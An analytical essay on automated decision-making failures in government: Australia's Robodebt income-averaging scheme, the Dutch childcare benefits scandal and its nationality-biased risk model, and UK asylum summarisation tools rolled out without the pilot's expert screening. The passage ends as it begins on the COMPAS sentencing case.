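Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, much as before. But under the old process, officials had confirmed most of the other 80% or so of cases from payslips or payroll records, whereas under the new one many of those people had not replied. The similar percentage is therefore weak evidence of whether the bills were right. Glenn did find that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low. He recommended a full evaluation before any expansion, but ministers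 mostly quoted his reassuring findings.

A month before he published, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge benefit decisions, had ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt. Several other members ruled the same way. Human Services didn't appeal. It corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2018 a critical article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, helped persuade Social Services to consult an outside law firm. In August the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not lawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

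### The end of the scheme and what followed

Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove the debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaged income was not enough by itself to prove a debt. The government settled the second case that November, accepting a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer base debts on averaging alone.

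In 2020 the government said it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. That November, on the day the trial was due to start, it settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Published counts of the people affected differ. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when Holmes reported, spoke of 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000. A third figure, 381,000, covers people who had paid something and were due a refund. Shorten's figure probably adds about 52,000 who received a bill but never paid. The largest figure may also include people who were reviewed but not billed, but the statement doesn't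 define "victim".

Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which began investigating in April 2025. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, were found not to have acted corruptly. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the evidence admissible in a criminal court, which excluded some of the most important admissions, was too weak.

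Clearing Morrison and Campbell of corruption doesn't overturn Holmes's criticism of them. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

### A hand-written rule

Robodebt was a rule-based system and did not use machine learning. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it "was not technically an AI system". He thought the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation might still be relevant to regulating AI.

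The case is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what a department may do with a tool that performs badly. It can't show how accurate a modern risk score is, or how often a language model leaves something important out of a summary. Anyone who understood the formula could see the problem, and the department had measured it. Officials might not have known about the errors in a more complicated model, but here they had the figures and went ahead, so a more explainable tool would not have been enough to protect people.

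Officials averaged income by hand in the first 100,000 cases under the new approach, so the unfair rule came before the software that applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. Having officials handle these cases did not protect recipients, because the department had told the officials to use averaging.

The debt notices also didn't explain how the department had calculated the debts, so the people who received them understood the rule much less well than the department did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them, and give people a clear way to seek a review.

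Robodebt offers only limited support for concerns about a gradual loss of human control, because officials could have stopped relying on averaging alone at any time. The government did so within about two months of accepting the Solicitor-General's advice.

### Mismatches, savings or disregard for the law

Workload probably wasn't the main cause of Robodebt. The best argument that it was is that nobody had time to examine 280,000 mismatches a year, but Human Services had had a similar backlog for about a decade, and nobody was waiting for a decision on those cases. If the department had mainly wanted to do its old job better, it could have hired people to check another 20,000 cases a year properly. Holmes thought the cases it had already checked had probably yielded most of the money anyway.

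Staff numbers after 2017 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that workload caused Robodebt. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. The department also added a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. It continued to use averaging despite the extra staff and human involvement.

The demand for savings grew in 2014. That July a minister proposed a government-wide plan for recovering debts, and managers in the branch that devised Robodebt came under growing pressure to carry out more reviews. In January 2015 Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Robodebt proposal followed within weeks. According to the summary of Holmes's report, the focus on savings meant that stopping the scheme was never an option. Some staff were certainly overworked, but the pressure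 on them was to produce savings.

Robodebt needed more than a savings target, since governments often set such targets and most departments pursue them lawfully. It also needed officials who were willing to keep the legal problem out of the Cabinet paper. If they had included it, the government would have had to ask Parliament to change the law retrospectively, and the scheme would probably have been abandoned or scaled back.

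The promised saving therefore looks like the main cause, because it gave people the motive to ignore the law. Their disregard for the law allowed the scheme to go ahead, and its cases came from the unexamined mismatches.

The promised savings explain why the scheme began better than why it continued. By 2018 it was becoming clear that the department would never collect what it had promised. Holmes inferred that the department's chief lawyer had not recommended independent advice in 2017 because she knew senior executives feared how it would affect their careers. That fear would have kept the scheme going even if the budget had stopped depending on it.

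These conclusions call for some caution. The government that set up the Royal Commission had promised it while campaigning against the party that ran Robodebt, and told it to find out who was responsible. Such an inquiry is more likely to find bad decisions than a shortage of staff. But the evidence that savings were the main cause comes largely from emails and briefings from the time, and Glenn's report, written before the change of government, contains the same planned numbers and the same reliance on shifting work from officials to claimants.

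Holmes recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a new law, and that departments record the assumptions behind their expected savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the budget reforms. If those rules had existed in March 2015, ministers would have received the 2014 warning when they approved the scheme. Holmes doubted that rules would be enough, because she thought the culture of the public service depended on what the government of the day wanted from it.

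## What caused the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt, where a formula calculated the false debts. A risk model helped choose which parents the tax authority examined, and officials and judges then turned small mistakes into debts of thousands of euros. For about ten years, until late 2019, a parent could be required to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a partly unpaid bill. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

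Most of the evidence comes from two official inquiries, both published in 2020. For *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. Its remit did not cover risk profiles that used nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined those in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Neither inquiry therefore weighed the risk-profiling model against the other causes.

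### Paying first and checking later

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, and parents pay the rest. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and works out the final amount afterwards. It had to pay within eight weeks, usually before anyone could check the application. About 583,000 households received the benefit at the time of the AP's report.

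The volume of payments influenced the law from the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that a department with so many payments to make had to work like a machine. Ministers were also in a hurry to launch the system, and until 2011 the department couldn't check claims before paying them because its computers were too poor. Officials sometimes checked a claim as much as five years later, long after the parents had spent the money on childcare.

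In 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer what to do about parents who hadn't paid their own share of childcare costs. He advised assessing each case individually and reducing the benefit, but said a stricter approach was arguable. The department regarded these parents as fraudsters, so it chose the stricter approach and cancelled their entire benefit without asking ministers first. The committee found that this all-or-nothing rule did not follow directly from the law, but the Council of State repeatedly upheld it, and the department extended it to paperwork errors.

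### What the risk model looked for

From 2013 the department used a model to score new applications and reported changes by how likely they were to be incorrect, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. The department's director told the AP that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. This was a sensible aim because the system paid claims first and checked them later.

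Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and produced a score from 0 to 1. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The AP describes the cut-off in two ways. In one description, the model assessed a month's applications at a time and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores. In the other, they checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Officials could not see which indicators had raised a score.

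A high score therefore meant only that a claim resembled earlier ones that officials had called incorrect. It was not evidence that the parent had lied. If officials had counted claims with a missing signature as incorrect, the model would tend to give high scores to people who forget signatures.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Citizenship has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners can claim only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated all non-Dutch applicants alike. Being non-Dutch raised the score, although the director said it never produced a high score by itself. A Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted as Dutch. The AP confirmed that the department used this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013, but nobody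 documented the model's earlier training. The authority dropped it because citizenship no longer helped to predict errors.

The AP concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. In response to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the government said that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejects this, and the government's claim is hard to accept because the model gave people different scores depending on whether they had Dutch nationality.

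Officials also searched by nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, so the alert concerned at most 2.5% of the people they investigated. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority (AP) that it did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director did not admit until April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

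The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for violations that included the use of the nationality indicator and the department's storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. According to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a further fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list covered at least 244,273 people.

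### From a score to a repayment demand

A hypothetical case shows how a score could lead to a family's financial ruin. In 2016, a mother who is not a Dutch citizen has childcare costs of €1,000 a month. The benefit covers €900 and she owes the other €100. After ten months, she has received €9,000 and should have paid €1,000 herself, but she can prove only €900 of that. She then reports a change in her childcare hours.

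| Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model | It scores the change at 0.85, partly because she is not Dutch |
| An official | He holds back the new payments and asks for contracts and receipts, without knowing why the model picked her |
| An official, following the all-or-nothing rule | He finds that €100 is missing, cancels the whole benefit and demands €9,000 |
| An official, following a fixed threshold | He suspects fraud, and because the debt is over €3,000 he labels it "intent or gross negligence" without further checks |
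| The courts | They uphold the demand |

The model was used only in the first step. Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended a parent's benefit, but the tax authority told the AP only that a manual check could delay payment of the new amount while officials asked for evidence.

The third step caused most of the harm. Bert Marseille, a law professor, told the committee that the department could have cut the benefit in proportion to the parent's missing contribution. In this case, 10% of the contribution was missing, so she would have repaid 10% of the benefit, or €900. Marseille was convinced that the courts would have accepted this, though another professor who advised the committee was less sure. If the department had collected only the missing contribution, she would have owed €100.

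The label in the fourth step took away her chance of an affordable payment plan. Normally the department would set a monthly amount based on her income. If that were €50, she would pay €1,200 over two years. Officials would then stop demanding the rest, but could deduct it from her benefits and tax refunds for three more years. With the label, she had to repay everything in 24 instalments of €375, and the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home if she fell behind. According to a 2019 note to ministers, officials had refused about two-thirds of requests for personal plans on grounds of intent or gross negligence. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

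The courts helped keep in place the all-or-nothing rule, which made parents repay their whole benefit if they had not paid their full contribution. In December 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, approved a plan to collect only the missing contributions from parents who had used an agency called De Appelbloesem. Two days later the Council of State upheld a full repayment demand. His officials then advised him that the law required full repayment, and he accepted their advice. The Council of State changed its reading of the law in October 2019, and the government ended the all-or-nothing rule that December.

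### Parents whom the model did not choose

Many families came under investigation because of the childcare provider they used. In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The tax authority responded that August by creating a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find middlemen who organised fraud. When the team suspected a provider, the benefits department often stopped payments to all of the provider's customers before examining any of them individually.

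Senior officials assumed that 80% of such a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. They accepted this approach without any data to support those figures. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on the best-known case, CAF 11, covered 232 families, about 46 of whom would have been innocent under the officials' assumption. The tax authority had concluded, after consulting investigators and prosecutors, that the provider had not committed fraud, but it still pursued the parents.

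In February 2014 managers also decided that officials could stop a benefit on "reasonable" doubt, rather than the "serious" doubt previously required. The director at the time told the committee that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud. The lower threshold closely resembles the rollback of safeguards in Swedish surveillance law.

The CAF team selected people of foreign descent even more disproportionately than the risk model did. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives odds ratios that compare these people's odds of selection with everyone else's. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the model and 16.10 for CAF. If each had selected 1% of other parents, the model would have selected about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent and CAF about 14%.

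These ratios don't show how much of the gap was due to prejudice, because providers often serve one community and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as income. But they make it unlikely that removing the model would have made the checks fair. The citizenship indicator also can't easily account for the model's whole gap, since many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so other indicators probably tracked descent indirectly.

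### A backlog of victims

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) includes a decree for paying this flat sum quickly. By June 2021, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward and 19,000 had received a payment. Those payments cost at least €570 million. The government was also compensating about 70,000 children.

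The flat payment, a shortcut for handling a large caseload, also went wrong. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid them €30,000 or more each, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Those payments total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and help for real victims took longer as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

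Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of individual cases, according to Rijksoverheid's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). As with UK asylum claims, clearing one queue left people waiting in others. Parents can object to their assessment, and those whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more through the government service MijnHerstel or an independent foundation, the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH). In Rijksoverheid's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the junior minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, warned in October that slow progress on both objections and extra claims threatened the government's target of making a final offer to every parent entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027.

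The foundation completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September. At 675 a month, it would complete about 10,100 claims in the 15 months from October 2026 to the deadline. At its present rate, it would complete 4,500 by then and need until the middle of 2029 to finish the rest. Parents already wait 180 days before the foundation starts on their claim, according to a parliamentary question in Moinat's *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Palmen has set up a task force to add capacity.

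In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the Hague district court held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). If other courts agree, many children of other victims could also sue.

### Too few staff, the hunt for fraud, or the repayment rule

The all-or-nothing rule is the main reason the debts were ruinous. It predated both the model and the campaign that followed the Bulgarian case, and parents who had used De Appelbloesem already faced demands as large as a typical year's salary. Without the rule, the mother in the example would have owed at most €900, no matter how high her score was or how suspicious the official was.

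The hunt for fraud led officials to apply the rule to so many parents and to mistake errors for dishonesty. In 2013 the finance ministry drew up a plan that gave the department €25 million a year for extra checks. Most of the money, €16.5 million, came from the social affairs ministry's childcare budget, and the department had to offset the full €25 million each year by reducing wrongful benefit payments. Managers used that figure to guide their work until 2019. Weekers told the committee that he hadn't known this, and that such a plan became a perverse incentive if managers treated it as a target.

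The rule also made the target easier to meet. In an illustrative case where each mistaken claim was worth €10,000, officials could raise €25 million by cancelling 2,500 claims, but would have to find 25,000 mistakes if they cut each claim by only a tenth. The target covered other benefits too, but the example shows why a department with a target might be slow to give up a harsh rule. In late 2014 the tax authority did propose reclaiming only the missing contribution, but officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, were unwilling to change it. The junior finance minister had offered to raise the issue with his colleague there but forgot to do so.

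Limited capacity mattered more than it did in Robodebt. The cabinet refused a hardship clause because of it, and poor computers let debts build up for years. The government that took office in 2010 also cut the tax authority's budget heavily. The clearest example is the €3,000 threshold, which according to Amnesty existed solely to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. The caseload pushed officials to replace individual judgement with a crude rule, without any AI, much as the workload view predicts.

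Extra staff didn't solve the problem. The department hired about 100 more people from April 2014, but parents kept receiving the same demands. The hunt for fraud made the backlog worse at the end of 2018, when the department postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them were doing extra checks to meet the €25 million target.

Under the compensation scheme, the same ministry again had far more cases than it could examine properly. This time politicians wanted it to pay quickly, and the mistakes NRC found favoured the claimants. A heavy caseload may explain why officials took shortcuts in both periods, but who gained from them seems to have depended on the political aim. The rule and the hunt for fraud were therefore probably the main causes of the scandal, while limited capacity contributed to it.

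### How far the model was responsible

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. It argues that the model amounted to racial profiling and was a "black box", so parents could not defend themselves and officials could not explain why they had chosen someone. The tax authority stressed that a high score always required several indicators and that a person then reviewed the claim. The two sides came closer after the AP reported, because the government accepted the AP's conclusions. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) confirmed that acceptance when the first fine was issued.

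Human review was a weak safeguard because an official who sees only a high score has little to weigh against it. The department's leaders had also told these officials that fraud had gone on long enough. The model's designers built it to find claims that might contain errors, so officials who treated selection as a sign of fraud were using the model for a task that its training did not cover.

The number of people the model selected is less clear. If the AP's first description means 100 cases a month, the model selected about 6,000 from 2014 to 2018. That would be far fewer than the 42,000 people who had come forward by 2021, even if every selection had led to a false accusation. The second description gives no upper limit, so the number could be much higher. Either way, the model can't account for the families in the De Appelbloesem case, which began before the model existed, or for those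 whom CAF pursued because of their provider.

The model contributed to the scandal mainly by directing checks disproportionately at people of foreign descent. This was a serious wrong in itself, and it exposed some families to repayment demands they would otherwise have escaped. The model did not set the size of the debts. With a milder repayment rule, an accurate and non-discriminatory model might even have helped parents by catching mistakes before they had spent the money.

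A wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, according to an MP's question in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* (Van Hijum, 2024). The tax authority has been slow to establish whether its other selection tools are sound. It sent the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), a plan for testing them only in December 2025, after what the AP's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) calls an urgent request.

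## Whether test results hold in actual use: asylum summaries, sentencing scores and tax audits

The Australian department knew that its method produced wrong debts and used it anyway. Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, was more careful with the AI it uses in asylum cases. It tested its tools on a small scale and published the results. But when it gave one tool to every asylum caseworker, it left out the main safeguard from the trial.

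Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that both run on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its findings are based on ministers' answers and letters, and on freedom of information responses.

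### What the 2024 pilot tested

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summaries, both in the same two offices. In the first, 60 officials used summaries and 15 worked without them; in the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. The officials with summaries logged 334 cases and the others 95. On average, those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49.

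Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's results therefore describe officials working with summaries that a specialist had already approved. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time. If checking a summary against a long transcript took a specialist 23 minutes, the ministry saved no time overall.

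Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar share satisfactory. They didn't trace any of the unsatisfactory ones to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and it says the pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes varied between groups of applicants.

The survey results are weaker than they look because few officials replied. In the first trial, 26 of the 60 officials answered, and the ministry discarded the second survey because it had 6 replies. The 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often mention, were 6 people, and the 77% who said the summaries helped them to understand a case quickly were 20. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, cites a news report that half of the officials who tried the tool said it had misinformed them. The published evaluation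 does not include that figure. If the report is right, the specialists missed some mistakes.

The evaluation acknowledges that the ministry chose the offices because they were available, not because they were typical, and that all the methods relied on what officials reported about their own work. It recommends fixing the tools' known limitations before any full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation afterwards. One limitation was that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, a feature the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple.

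The policy search pilot ran in two other offices from October to December 2024, with 50 officials using the chatbot and 30 working without it. The chatbot saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users said 82% of their queries returned enough information and references, but only 54% of those surveyed said they would keep using it. The evaluation mentions no expert check on the chatbot's answers before officials saw them, so in that respect this pilot was closer to ordinary work.

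### Launch without the screening

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool by July 2025, and the summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. The pilot's two test groups had at most 105 people in total. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about asylum applications* (2026), the ministry employed the equivalent of 2,028 full-time asylum caseworkers at the end of 2025.

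On 10 April an MP asked what the ministry knew about the tools' error rates. The minister replied a week before the launch with the pilot figures from 2024 (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Norris wrote in another answer, published the day after the launch, that the approach to evaluating the summary tool was still "being set out". So the ministry had not finished arranging the monitoring that its own evaluation recommended for the early stages.

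| | 2024 pilot | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | At most 105 officials in two offices | All asylum caseworkers |
| Expert checks | Every summary, before use | 203 summaries by the end of July |
| Share found faulty | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after a second |
| Faulty summaries | Specialists removed them | Officials received any that nobody checked |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the results of those 203 checks. At first review 22% failed, and 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second review failed again. The second-review failure rate doesn't represent the whole sample, because reviewers already had doubts about those 56. The 30 summaries that failed twice are 15% of all those checked.

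*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed the first review and 45 failed. Reviewers probably flagged the remaining 19 for a second look without failing them.

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries is probably between 17% and 28% at first review and between 10% and 20% after both reviews. Even the lower range starts slightly above the pilot's 9%, but the 9% is an estimate from a few hundred cases, so chance could account for some of the difference.

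### Why 9% and 22% may not measure the same thing

In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, as Illingworth explains, reviewers used a form with five criteria. A summary failed only if it was no use for getting to know the case or if it scored 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also scored relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone could not make a summary fail.

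Some summaries would therefore fail only the current standard, and others only the pilot's. An accurate but useless summary would fail now but might have been kept in the pilot. A readable, consistent summary that omitted the applicant's arrest could pass now, although the specialists in 2024 should have removed such a summary. If omissions are common, the failure rate by the pilot's standard could be higher than 22%. The Home Office could find out by marking the same 203 summaries by that standard.

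The claim that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries is much less secure. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth multiplied an average monthly caseload of 17,515 by four to get about 70,000, and acknowledges that this is an estimate. The estimate is probably far too high. Only 32,401 applications were awaiting an initial decision at the end of June 2026, so the monthly figures must count many cases more than once. The tool also wasn't in general use for most of April.

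The ministry's routine target is to check 2% of decisions and 2% of interviews. The 203 checks would reach 2% only if the tool had produced about 10,000 summaries or fewer, which is possible.

A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the error rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, but applicants are less protected when a smaller share is checked. In the pilot, specialists would have removed about 90 of every 1,000 summaries. At the failure rates found since April, between 150 and 220 of every 1,000 are faulty, and nearly all of those go to the officials who decide the claims.

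### The Home Office's reply

Ministers don't dispute that the tool makes mistakes, but they say it can't decide a claim and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding one. Norris added that regular quality checks cover whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If officials read the whole transcript, a bad summary should usually do little harm, because they will see its errors.

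Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved by reviewing the transcript faster, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. That's a little too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and according to the evaluation, the tool also helps officials return to a case after a break. But the pilot didn't record whether officials read every page, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from skipping pages.

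Caseworkers must read the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that they don't have to check the tools' output against it. The monthly quality check covers whether they read the evidence, but not the summary itself. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 5,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, caseworkers would have received 750 bad ones and either not noticed most of them or not bothered to report them.

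An applicant may correct the interview record but not the summary of it, because the ministry doesn't show applicants the summary or tell them that it uses the tool. Applicants would be the people most likely to notice an omission.

The ministry has also ruled out an independent audit for now, because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", according to Illingworth. The tools should improve as they change, but more summaries need checking because the results from one version may not hold for the next. Outsiders can't easily examine the original test either, because a ruling by the information regulator, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), allowed the ministry to withhold further material from the pilot evaluation.

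Checks on the policy search tool have weakened since its launch. In April 2026 Norris said that experts were still testing it alongside the ministry's country policy team, although there was no standard operating procedure for using it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), an official inspection report, then described the tool's effectiveness and reliability as varied. By August Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. This supports the claim that safeguards lapse after a rollout, but it does not show that workload was responsible, because Turley's reasons for stopping are not known.

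Ministers are also considering other uses. In March 2026 Norris mentioned an assistant for writing asylum letters, and according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament, the government will build on both existing tools when it reviews whether refugees still need protection. These reviews depend on whether the refugee's home country or personal circumstances have changed significantly. The 2024 pilot didn't cover them, and a summary written for the first decision may omit details that matter only later, such as which relatives stayed behind.

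### Backlog, targets and unapproved chatbots

There was a backlog during the pilots. According to Foxglove, 90,686 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of 2024. When an MP asked in December 2025 whether the ministry had considered using AI to help with the backlog, the minister described these two tools in reply (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*).

The Home Office had met its own target for the queue by the time it gave the summary tool to every caseworker. Officials regarded anything below 50,000 cases as a normal, or "frictional", level, and the queue reached that level in November 2025, five months before the launch. By that measure there was no longer a backlog of initial decisions, although the appeals queue was at a record high. The backlog can explain why the Home Office wanted the tool, but it is a poor explanation for launching it without the screening.

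A shortage of experienced staff is a more plausible explanation. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, and people typically left after about 11 months. Screening every summary would have taken a lot of time from specialists, who also had to check decisions and help new colleagues. The ministry may not have had enough specialists, though no published document gives this as the reason.

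The same department had dropped checks to clear a backlog before it had either tool. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the borders inspectorate (ICIBI), found that the department had sacrificed routine quality checks for productivity. Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022, and only one of them had gone through formal quality assurance. This is some of the best evidence for the workload view, because the inspectors directly connect the missing checks to the effort to clear old cases.

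Decision-makers were still under pressure to produce decisions afterwards. In a July 2025 survey of 252 of them, 84% told inspectors that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said managers prioritised its quality. About 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level.

Tuckett also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the ministry does not permit Copilot for either. In the survey, 38 people said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Some of those uses may have been allowed, and managers said they had dealt with the improper ones. Still, the improper use is the kind of untested shortcut that Lipsky's account predicts, and it is a more serious departure from validated use than anything in the official rollout.

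The quality of the interviews limits what any test of the summaries can show. In the year to October 2025, only 64% of the interviews that reviewers sampled were satisfactory. Inspectors saw cases in which officials asked applicants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts. An accurate summary of such an interview will have the same gaps, and a reviewer who compares it with the transcript will pass it.

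### Why a better model would still need a new test

A current model would very probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o in a 50-page transcript, so the Home Office could reasonably switch. But the pilot results wouldn't apply to the new model, because the harm depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and which ones officials miss.

Suppose an asylum office's current tool produces 150 faulty summaries per 1,000, most with obvious faults such as the wrong country or a muddled date. If officials catch 80% of them, they miss 30. A newer model produces only 50 faulty summaries per 1,000, but these read smoothly and usually just leave out a fact. If officials catch 20% of those, they miss 40. The new model makes a third as many mistakes but misleads officials more often. These figures are invented, and the result could easily go the other way, so the office would have to measure how many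 faulty summaries its officials miss with each tool.

A new model may also respond differently to the same instructions, or work better in some kinds of cases and worse in others. An average improvement could hide a decline for, say, applicants whose interpreters spoke poor English.

The retest need not be expensive, because the ministry already has 203 transcripts with marked summaries. It could run the new model on the same transcripts, have specialists mark the results without knowing which model wrote each summary, and then add a new sample of difficult cases. This might take a few weeks.

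Nobody outside the ministry can be sure that the pilot tested the current model, because no published government document names the model, as Illingworth notes. OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May 2024, the month the pilot began, so the pilot may have used an older model.

### A supervision score in the courtroom

The Home Office used the summary tool for the task it had tested but changed the working conditions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a tool that was being used for a task other than its original one.

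COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial set of risk scores. It estimates how likely someone is to reoffend from their criminal record and interview answers, based on what happened to similar people. Its developers intended it to help corrections staff decide how closely to supervise offenders and which treatment to offer them.

Police linked Eric Loomis to a 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk COMPAS scores on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

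Even if the COMPAS risk score predicted reoffending well, that wouldn't validate it for choosing a sentence. A probation officer needs to know who is likely to reoffend and what might prevent it. A judge also has to decide how much punishment the crime deserves, which the score doesn't address. The score also doesn't show whether prison would reduce this person's risk of reoffending more than treatment would. The same high score could lead a probation officer to offer more help and a judge to impose more time in prison.

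The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it. It ruled that judges could consider the scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also could not be the deciding factor in whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. Judges had to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score.

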